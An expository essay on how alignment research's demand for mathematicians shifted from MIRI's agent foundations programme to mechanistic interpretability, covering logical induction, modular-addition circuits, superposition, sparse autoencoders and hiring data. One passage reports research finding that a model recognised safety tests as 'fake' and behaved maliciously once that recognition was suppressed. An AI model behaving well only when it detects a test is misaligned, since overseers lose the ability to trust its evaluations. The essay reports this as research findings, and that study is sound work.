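# Mechanistic interpretability and singular learning theory as employers of mathematicians and physicists in AI alignment

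## What agent foundations wanted from mathematicians, and how that demand fell

AI alignment research aims to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people want them to. For much of the 2010s, the field needed mathematicians mainly for agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on the nature of agency, goals, reasoning and decision-making, done largely without experiments on trained models. The main employer was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024. By then, mathematicians and physicists had begun to find jobs in newer kinds of alignment research that start from existing AI systems. How well these jobs replaced the earlier ones depends partly on what agent foundations research was meant to achieve.

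MIRI published the programme in 2014 as a technical research agenda with six supporting papers. It added the phrase "agent foundations" to the title in 2016 to distinguish this agenda from a second one, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein's case for the programme, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), begins with the tendency of search processes to find solutions nobody foresaw. They cite a genetic algorithm that was supposed to produce an oscillator but instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A system smarter than its designers would surprise them more, and at far higher stakes, so good behaviour in tests would not justify trusting it. The designers would also need to know exactly what problem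 they wanted the system to solve.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that would do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon did for chess in 1950, when he described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No machine could build the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their practical shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that practice has come before theory in many fields, but held that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people.

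### Probabilities for unproved theorems

One of the problems on their list is logical uncertainty. Suppose you know exactly which machine is inside a box, but the machine is so complicated that you can't work out which of two chutes a ball will drop from. Standard probability theory can represent uncertainty about the world, such as which machine is in the box, but not this kind, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what she knows.

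*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a digit of π. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because arithmetic alone settles φ, so a reasoner who obeys the rule must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so she must give φ a probability of zero. Yet anyone who hasn't computed the digit should give φ a probability of about 10%. One repair is to enforce the inequality only after someone has proved the implication, but this leaves open what to believe before the proof arrives, when a probability would be useful.

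Their solution treats beliefs as prices. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give the shorter account of the parts:

- Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which she will both buy and sell.
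- A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day.
- A deductive process, in effect a slow theorem prover, adds to a growing list of proved sentences.
- A trader is a sequence of rules, one for each day, that turn that day's prices into orders to buy and sell.

A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. "Possible" covers every assignment of true and false consistent with what the prover has shown so far. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader that runs in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently) exploits it.

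Suppose, for example, that the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents forever, for larger and larger n. A trader can sell her those shares, collect 30 cents on each, and pay out a dollar on roughly one in ten, gaining 20 cents a share on average. A market that satisfies the criterion must therefore bring the price to about 10 cents, provided no fast method of predicting the digits exists. Prices must also converge, because if the price of some sentence swung up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

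Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable market of this kind exists for any deductive process. They also collected twelve properties that logicians and philosophers had wanted from a good reasoner. They built their criterion to secure two of them (the method is computable, and no efficient bettor can exploit it) and derived the other ten. They themselves called the method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources and makes no decisions, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

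All five authors gave MIRI as their affiliation, and the paper is typical of the work MIRI wanted mathematicians to do. Such work requires logic, probability, some complexity theory and a taste for finding the right definition, but no data.

Another problem drew on decision theory and game theory. Suppose a deterministic program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. (In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated.) Neither copy can physically affect the other, so standard causal reasoning recommends defection. But the copies are bound to choose alike, and a program that took this into account would cooperate and do better. This reasoning is hard to make precise because the program will take only one action, and a theory must specify what would follow from an action that a deterministic program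 does not take. Soares and Fallenstein also considered opponents that run the same algorithm in another programming language, or match the agent only 98% of the time. They cited one partial success, by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, who showed that programs with access to each other's source code can sometimes cooperate reliably, based on what they can prove about each other, without leaving themselves open to exploitation.

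Another problem came from mathematical logic. An AI system designing a smarter successor might try to reason that the successor thinks as it does, that its own thinking is sound, and that the successor's thinking is therefore sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to this argument, because a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency.

### MIRI's retreat

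Few other organisations wanted people for these problems, partly because Soares and Fallenstein had deliberately chosen "uncrowded" topics that ordinary AI research might never address. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial, because plenty of people already worked on it. MIRI itself depended on a few donors. According to its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), it had received $4.38 million that year from one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, and about $2 million from everyone else.

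Agent foundations was also a fairly short phase in MIRI's history, which its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* recounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky stopped believing that such a system would be benevolent by default, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 mostly on building communities. Agent foundations research became a main focus in 2013, and in 2017 the institute moved its main effort to new "engineering-heavy" research directions.

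MIRI was already looking beyond mathematicians years before it wound anything down. MIRI (2017) sought exceptional software engineers in that year's fundraiser while continuing its work on agent foundations, and MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) appealed to engineers again. Spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to about $3.5 million in 2018, according to MIRI (2018), and to more than $7.4 million in 2020. The 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. Engineers probably account for a good part of the remaining growth, given where MIRI had put its main effort, so the rising budget isn't good evidence of rising demand for logicians.

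In December 2020 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that the unpublished research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". That research sought a basis for AI that did not rely on today's machine-learning methods. He was not referring to agent foundations, though the statement is easily misread that way. In the same document, MIRI named two pieces of abstract theory as its most interesting public work of the year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as something to derive instead of assume. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, developed with Alex Appel, deals with reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider.

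The wind-down took about three and a half years. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) dates the first cuts to its alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, and its turn towards public awareness and governance to 2023. Agent foundations got what MIRI calls "smaller-scale support" in 2021 and 2022. In the update, MIRI ranks policy and communications above research, but it also mentions expanding the research team and includes a dissent from a staff member who thought research was still what MIRI did best. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI repeated that support for technical research would continue.

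Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI capabilities advanced they had grown steadily more pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. The leadership considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds, but did neither. MIRI praised the team's results and did not suggest that its questions were the wrong ones. In a comment on the newsletter's LessWrong copy (MIRI, 2024), a staff member wrote that the leaders lacked enough hope in the work to keep paying for it, though the commenter thought it good that the work existed.

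MIRI made the decision because it no longer wanted this kind of mathematician, not because it lacked money. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million in every year from 2019 to 2023, expected to end 2024 with reserves of $16 million, and was hiring communications specialists and governance researchers.

No other institution was ready to employ the researchers who left MIRI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) reported that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no funding yet. He had spent much of that year's research time on MIRI's deliberations and then on applications. Some supporters set up AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network) to raise money for several former MIRI researchers together. It raised relatively little, according to another comment beneath MIRI's newsletter, and the researchers went back to applying for grants individually.

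### Trained networks

In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had no working design for a smarter-than-human system to examine, so they studied idealised reasoners. The alignment research that has since hired people with similar training starts from trained neural networks, which agent foundations could mostly ignore.

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. The adjustable numbers in those steps are called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. For each input, every layer computes new intermediate numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's results. The parameters stay the same from one input to the next.

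Engineers give the parameters random starting values and choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. This loss is about 0.7 when the probability was one half and about 4.6 when it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the parameters automatically by computing the loss on a batch of examples, working out which way to move each parameter to lower the loss, moving them all a small step, and repeating this a very large number of times. This procedure is usually called gradient descent. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of pieces, each with its own list of activations. Each layer updates each piece's list partly by drawing on the lists of other pieces.

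When training ends, the engineers have parameters that work but no explanation of how they work. Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations its internal parts perform. For instance, a researcher might propose that a certain group of activations records whether a name has already appeared in the text, then alter those activations and check whether the output changes as predicted.

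### Posts, people and questions

Demand here means the number of funded posts and stipends for which someone wants a given kind of training. It is distinct from the value of the work, since an employer can think well of research and still stop funding it, as MIRI did with its agent foundations team.

The claim that alignment lost its demand for mathematicians could mean that there are fewer agent foundations jobs, because MIRI ended its salaried positions and others did not replace them. It could also mean that fewer people with this training earn a living in alignment at all, or that fewer people work on the original questions, such as what a limited reasoner should believe about a theorem she hasn't proved.

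Demski's case shows how easily posts, people and research questions can fare differently, so each needs to be assessed separately. In the summer of 2024 his post was gone and he had no salary, but his team had left intending to continue the same research. If he had instead taken a job on an interpretability team, the number of employed mathematicians would have recovered, but the old questions would have had one fewer researcher (unless interpretability turns out to address them, which people in the field dispute). When such a team hires a physicist who has never read any agent foundations work, alignment gains a post for someone with mathematical training, but nobody who left MIRI is better off.

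## The mathematics inside mechanistic interpretability

Interpretability researchers mostly use mathematics that a physics or mathematics graduate already knows, such as Fourier analysis, linear algebra, probability and sometimes group theory. In the best-known example, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains almost completely how a small transformer adds numbers.

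### Addition on a circle

The task is addition modulo a prime p, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p, much as five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues chose p = 113, trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but kept failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

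The network's method amounts to putting the numbers on a circle. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, let w = 2πk/p, and place each number x at the angle wx. Adding p to x takes you round k full turns to the same point, so adding angles is the same as adding modulo p. But the network holds each point as a pair of coordinates, cos(wx) and sin(wx), and adding coordinates doesn't add angles. Two school identities do:

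cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network must then give every candidate answer c a score, and the highest score wins. A third identity supplies the score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns. The angle here is 2πk(a+b−c)/p, so the cosine is 1 only if p divides k(a+b−c). Since p is prime and doesn't divide k, it must then divide a+b−c, so c is the right answer.

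Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, where the right answer is 1. With k = 1, the number 3 sits at (−0.901, 0.434) and 5 sits at (−0.223, −0.975). The first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62, and the second gives about 0.78. The point (0.62, 0.78) is where the number 1 sits. The scores for all seven candidates, at each of the three distinct frequencies, are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
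|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

Any single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. With p = 113, the next-best answer would score about 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Adding frequencies widens the gap because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency tends to score badly at another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

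This trigonometry holds whether or not any network uses it, so the case that this network uses it depends on measurements. Nanda and colleagues fitted the network's 1.4 million scores with five cosine terms, one for each frequency, and accounted for 95% of the variance. Replacing the real scores with the fitted ones lowered the error on unseen pairs. Deleting the five frequencies from the network reduced it to guessing, while deleting all the others slightly improved its performance.

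Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they looked for it at earlier stages of training and found it growing steadily while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Accuracy jumped suddenly later, as weight decay (a standard training technique that shrinks parameters) removed the memorised answers. They hoped that measures of such growth would help people predict abrupt changes in larger models. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, researchers typically derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, so they can't use them to predict a jump that hasn't happened yet.

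### How neurons multiply

The identities call for products, yet a neuron only adds up its inputs and applies a fixed function to the sum. The usual function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The trick is easier to see with a neuron that squares. Suppose it adds cos(wa+φ) and cos(wb+ψ), where φ and ψ are arbitrary shifts, and squares the result. The square contains 2cos(wa+φ)cos(wb+ψ), which equals

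cos(w(a+b)+φ+ψ) + cos(w(a−b)+φ−ψ).

If the neuron contributes to the score of c with weight cos(wc+φ+ψ), then averaging over many neurons with random shifts eliminates every term in which the shifts don't cancel. This leaves ½cos(w(a+b−c)), the required score.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the same arrangement works with ReLU neurons, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) addresses why training would find this arrangement. It describes a kind of lottery in which the frequencies compete inside each neuron from a random start.

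Training doesn't always find the same mechanism. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that use the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The line from the centre through that midpoint lies at half the angle w(a+b), so a network can recover the sum from an average, using absolute values instead of multiplication. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the two mechanisms are versions of one algorithm. Each neuron narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on its own circle, and the network picks the number these sets have in common. The Chinese remainder theorem similarly identifies a number from its remainders after division by several small numbers.

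They also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, assuming that neurons already behave like cosines. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that six random frequencies give a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by at least a tenth of the maximum score. The original network used a similar number, five.

### Other groups, and a dispute

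Addition modulo p is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each. Another is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where the rule is to do one reordering after another and the result can depend on which comes first. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), which means that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. Every representation of a finite group breaks up into irreducible ones, which don't break up any further.

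*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks combine group elements by looking up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplying them, and scoring each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, as it is when c = ab. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations of the plane. A rotation by θ has trace 2cos θ, so the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), and the circle method is a special case.

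In a network trained on S5, two of the group's irreducible representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Networks that started from different random parameters learned different representations, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general method but not its details.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. Apart from one trivial case, it found no sign that the network multiplied matrices. Almost every neuron grouped the reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all those that send item 1 to place 5. The simplest neurons track parity, which is whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Such a neuron receives +1 or −1 for each input, depending on its parity, with the signs reversed for the right input. If the two inputs have the same parity,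 the sum is zero and their product is even; otherwise the sum is +2 or −2 and the product is odd. ReLU lets through +2 but not −2, so the network needs a second neuron to detect −2. Stander and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which detects both, and the error fell, which the matrix method gave no reason to expect.

The two groups could disagree about such a small network because a function that is constant on cosets is also built from only a few irreducible representations, so much of the evidence fitted both accounts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons combine. In their account, the neurons use a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For one four-dimensional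 representation of S5, the set can be as small as five vectors, and the circuit needs 25 neurons. For another four-dimensional representation, the smallest set has ten vectors, and the circuit needs 100 neurons. This difference would explain why networks learn the first representation more often.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. Of 100 networks, 45 received a guarantee of at least 95%, but about half received none. The coset explanation yielded no useful guarantee for any of them. When Wu and colleagues repeated the coset researchers' experiments on a network for which the coset explanation could not hold, the results still seemed to support it, so those experiments were weaker evidence than they had appeared.

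Newer work proves what training produces, whereas earlier work described finished networks. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) analyses a network that learns the irreducible representations one at a time, in order of their importance to how the inputs are encoded. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (along with its complex conjugate). Within that representation, the weights form a matrix of rank one, as in the account by Wu and colleagues. But the theorem concerns neurons that square their inputs, and training on the complete table, which leaves no unseen pairs to generalise to. It therefore doesn't settle what the ReLU networks in the dispute were doing.

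Similar structure appears in larger systems. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) cites reports of Fourier features in large language models doing arithmetic, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the same products of sines and cosines in an image generator. Arithmetic is unusually easy to interpret, though, because mathematicians had described this structure long before any network learned it.

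Much of this work was done outside AI companies' interpretability teams. Nanda and two of his four co-authors on the addition paper listed themselves as independent researchers, as did three of the four researchers on Wu's paper. Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy supported two of the researchers on Wu's paper.

### More features than dimensions

Nobody can write down the correct explanation of a language model in advance, so researchers first have to find the model's parts. They usually assume that a network represents features (properties of the input, such as "this text is French") as directions in its activation space. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) attributed this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than its activation space has dimensions by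 using nearly orthogonal directions.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. In that arrangement, if only one feature is present, at strength 1, it also produces readings of 0.31 along the directions of its two neighbours and −0.81 along those of the two far corners. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading brings the neighbours' readings to zero, and ReLU then sets the negative ones to zero. This fails when neighbouring features are present together, so the scheme works well only if features are sparse, meaning rarely present.

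Two dimensions give little idea of how much room there is in thousands. Let the activations have d = 4,096 numbers and choose directions at random. The overlap between two of them (the cosine of the angle between them) averages zero and is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016. The chance that it exceeds ε in size is at most 2exp(−dε²/2), which for ε = 0.1 is about 2.6 in a billion. Among N directions there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below N²exp(−dε²/2). As long as this is no more than 1, some choice of directions must have no such pair. Solving for N gives

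N ≈ exp(dε²/4) = exp(10.24) ≈ 28,000,

or almost seven times the number of dimensions.

The result is very sensitive to ε. An allowance of 0.2 gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions, but 0.05 gives only 13, which is useless because a 4,096-dimensional space has 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions. Small overlaps also add up. With 40 features present at once, their combined interference with the reading of any other feature is about 0.1.

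The bound shows that there is room for superposition, but not that a trained network uses it. Elhage and colleagues said they didn't know how far their toy results carried over to real networks. They considered three definitions of a feature, their central concept, chose one that they admitted was slightly circular, and advised against committing to any definition too early. The logicians at MIRI instead started with a definition and derived most of their results from it.

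*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) extends the toy model to 1,000 features. In its experiments, networks represented most features either fully or hardly at all, and they represented frequent features better. Weight decay worked well for adjusting the amount of superposition.

### Recovering the features

To interpret a network in superposition, researchers have to solve an inverse problem. Given 4,096 activations, they must find the few directions, among perhaps tens of thousands, that add up to those activations. Mathematicians who work on compressed sensing can recover a sparse signal from few measurements, but they usually know the directions beforehand, whereas interpretability researchers also have to learn them.

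Many of them turned to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Given activations x, an SAE computes a strength fᵢ for each dictionary entry, sets the negative ones to zero, and rebuilds x as the sum of the entries' directions (each of length 1) multiplied by their strengths. Training minimises

|x − rebuilt x|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

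over a very large number of activations. The first part demands accuracy. The second charges for every bit of strength used, and λ sets the price. Researchers then read the passages of text where an entry is strong, guess what it stands for, and check by turning it up or down inside the model.

The pentagon shows why the sparsity penalty helps. Describing one corner by its own direction gives a penalty of 1. Describing the same point as a mixture of the two neighbouring directions takes 1.62 of each, for a penalty of 3.24, so training favours the simpler description. But the penalty can also favour the wrong features. Suppose "cat" and "car" have perpendicular directions and always occur together, each at strength 1. Two entries then give a penalty of 2, while a merged "cat and car" entry gives 1.41. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations very accurately with features that the model doesn't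 use. Only experiments on the model can reveal this, and some teams have since cut back their SAE research.

### Words as directions

In July 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a method that obtains its directions by calculus instead of training a dictionary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) starts from the residual stream, the running vector in a transformer that every layer reads from and adds to. A small change to this vector at a middle layer changes the final vector, both at that point in the text and at later ones. For small changes the relation is linear, and the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, describes it.

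When computed on a single prompt, this matrix mixes a direction's general effect with effects specific to that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts. They then applied the model's own final step, which turns a vector into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. This gives each token a direction at each layer that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. A physicist would recognise this as measuring a system's average response to a small push.

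As in superposition, there are more directions than dimensions, because there are more tokens than dimensions. The directions together may span the whole space, and the same activations can be described in terms of them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues again rely on sparsity, and define the J-space as the set of all vectors that combine a few of these directions with positive strengths. They admit that the number that counts as "a few" is somewhat arbitrary. The advantage over an SAE is that every direction comes with a word attached.

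Experiments showed that a model needs these directions for more than choosing words, which the derivation does not imply. With its J-space suppressed, a model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the method picked up "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In some safety tests it picked up "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model had recognised that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in tests where it had not before. If this result holds up, a model's good behaviour in a test can depend on its recognising the test, which is close to the worry about testing that Soares and Fallenstein began with.

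In its basic form, the method misses concepts that take more than one token to express, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. The "global workspace" of the title comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts a small part of its activity to many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues claim a similarity of function and take no position on subjective experience. Anthropic sought comment from two outside neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache, who report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey before publication, and that the research changed partly in response. Their role was closer to peer review than to independent replication.

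## What interpretability teams look for when they hire

Employers don't necessarily hire interpretability researchers for their mathematics. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper on modular addition, now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, he said that newcomers need basic linear algebra and good intuition, but not the skills of a mathematics olympiad competitor. Job advertisements for interpretability researchers also contain little about mathematics and a lot about programming.

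### What three companies ask for

Anthropic's advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, OpenAI's for a *Researcher, Interpretability* and Goodfire's for a *Research Scientist* all date from the first months of 2026, close enough together to compare. Goodfire is a San Francisco interpretability company whose customers include the Mayo Clinic.

| Employer | Research background | Programming | Earlier interpretability work | Salary |
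|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong record in any field; bachelor's degree or equivalent experience | Python; everyone on the team writes code | Some | $315,000–560,000 |
| OpenAI | PhD or research experience in computer science, machine learning or a related field | Python or a similar language; two years of research engineering | Experience in interpretability, AI safety or something close to them | None given |
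| Goodfire | PhD or equivalent experience in machine learning, computer science or a quantitative science | Fluent Python and a machine-learning library such as PyTorch | Preferred | $200,000–400,000 |

None of the three companies names mathematics or physics as a suitable degree. Goodfire's "quantitative science" surely includes physics and probably mathematics. Anthropic accepts research in any field, and mentions physics only to explain that it sees AI research as an empirical science. A mathematician applying to OpenAI might be able to argue that mathematics is a "related field", but she would also need two years of research engineering experience, a requirement that is less open to interpretation.

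The companies mostly describe a good candidate rather than set requirements, and Anthropic urges people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification. Anthropic lists a research record and some interpretability work among the things that might make someone a good fit, but it says the role requires Python.

These criteria date back to at least April 2024, when a copy of Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* listed the same five points about what makes a good fit, word for word. That copy also included physics among the areas in which the company's staff had experience, a mention missing from the 2026 copy. The line was part of a general description of the company, so its removal probably means little. The salary range in 2024 was $280,000 to $600,000. In spring 2026 a job board gave a range of $350,000 to $850,000 for the same role, though a job board is a weaker source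 than the company.

Anthropic was more flexible with engineers. In its job listing *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, also from 2024, it looked for significant software engineering experience and a wish to learn more about interpretability. A good programmer could apparently learn the research on the job, but Anthropic did not offer good mathematicians who could not yet program a similar chance to learn programming.

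Goodfire may have become more open to people from other sciences. Its 2025 advertisement for a *Founding Research Scientist* listed only computer science, machine learning and related fields, and required five years of relevant experience. By April 2026, the company had added the quantitative sciences and lowered the requirement to two years. But a founding scientist is a more senior hire, so the differences may reflect the jobs more than a change in Goodfire's hiring preferences.

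OpenAI's wording has changed less. In June 2025 it sought a strong background in "engineering, quantitative reasoning, and the research process" in its posting for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Interpretability*, and it used the same phrase in March 2026. Later in 2026, OpenAI still had an interpretability job under its alignment team, among the 886 jobs it listed.

Google DeepMind puts less weight on formal categories. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, write that its safety team isn't looking for any one "type" of person, and that they think of everyone they hire as a "member of technical staff", with some leaning towards engineering and others towards science. But the preferred qualifications in Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, from the same month, are applied research on the safety of leading AI systems and experience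 training large models, and few people acquire either in a mathematics department.

These advertisements are evidence of demand for researchers who program, and mathematicians are only one of several groups who can meet it. MIRI's agent foundations jobs were different, because a programmer who knew no logic or probability theory could hardly have done them.

### Where the staff came from

When Anthropic's interpretability team was recruiting in July 2023, its leader, Chris Olah, wrote that most members had previously worked in other fields, including physics, mathematics, neuroscience and software engineering. One had left astronomy about a year earlier, and another had just paused a PhD to join. Olah also wrote that three of Anthropic's seven founders had PhDs in physics.

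We can't calculate a percentage from Olah's remarks because he put mathematics and software engineering in the same list, so "most" could mean a team of physicists with a few programmers or the reverse. The three physics PhDs belong to founders of the whole company, so they aren't evidence about the interpretability team in particular.

A proper count would require a list of everyone on the team at a given date and the subject of each person's highest degree. Public biographies are a poor substitute, because people with physics doctorates are probably more likely to mention their education than people without doctorates. Author lists on papers can include collaborators from other teams. Even a perfect count would cover only the people the company hired. If half the team had trained in physics, a physicist's chances could still be poor if physicists had made up three-quarters of the applicants.

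Olah's remarks show that a background in physics or mathematics did not disqualify applicants in 2023. It is less clear whether hiring today would produce the same mix of backgrounds. According to Wiblin, interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in the five years before his interview with Nanda. When the field was tiny, a team that wanted to expand had to recruit from other fields. A physicist who applies now competes with people who have already published interpretability research.

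Nanda thinks the field is probably too popular compared with other alignment research, though he wants more people in alignment as a whole. He attributes the popularity partly to the romance of understanding an alien mind. Interpretability also has better teaching materials than newer kinds of safety research, and beginners need less computing power than in most of machine learning, so the field is easy to enter for mathematicians and everyone else.

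### The MATS interviews

The broadest evidence on what alignment employers wanted comes from 31 anonymous interviews with people in the field, conducted in 2024 by MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. MATS sorted researchers into three types. Connectors are theorists who come up with new research directions. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Amplifiers are managers and communicators who make other researchers more productive.

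Large AI laboratories mostly wanted experienced Iterators with a strong background in machine learning, because their safety teams had long lists of experiments that nobody had found time to run. Small organisations also wanted Iterators. Most had formed around one Connector with a plan and needed people to carry it out, so they had little use for someone with a different plan. Amplifiers became important once an organisation approached 20 full-time staff.

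Theorists couldn't easily avoid this by working independently. The funders MATS interviewed thought they already had plenty of talented applicants, and preferred proposals within a few established directions to a stream of new ones. Academics rated Connectors more highly than the companies did, but they also mainly wanted Iterators.

Employers and MATS saw some value in theory despite the low demand for Connectors. MATS believed that an experienced Connector could change the direction of the field, and most organisations would have made an exception for someone with a strong record of influential ideas. But MATS suspected that alignment was attracting too many inexperienced Connectors for the jobs available, and one interviewee complained that plenty of people already offered ideas, few of them good.

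Part of the explanation may be that Iterators are easier to judge. An employer can compare two candidates' papers and code, or give them a programming test. MATS's interviewees mostly thought that the reliable way to recognise a promising Connector was to have several experts talk with her, usually over weeks. A company with hundreds of applicants can't do that for many of them, so it might hire mostly Iterators even if it valued both types equally.

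None of this depends on what someone studied. A mathematician who likes running experiments can be an Iterator, and many computer scientists would rather invent theories. But the findings were discouraging for the people who left MIRI, because they had mostly been doing what MATS would call a Connector's work.

The study was also slanted by MATS's interest in research on current and future AI technology and its preference for theory grounded in experiments. MATS acknowledged that theorists outside this area had few opportunities. One critic objected at the time that theoretical mathematics is as technical as research can be, with or without experiments. The objection applies to the results as well as the wording, because a survey of employers who do experimental work will naturally find that they want experimenters. MATS also covered alignment research generally, so its findings are not specific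 to interpretability.

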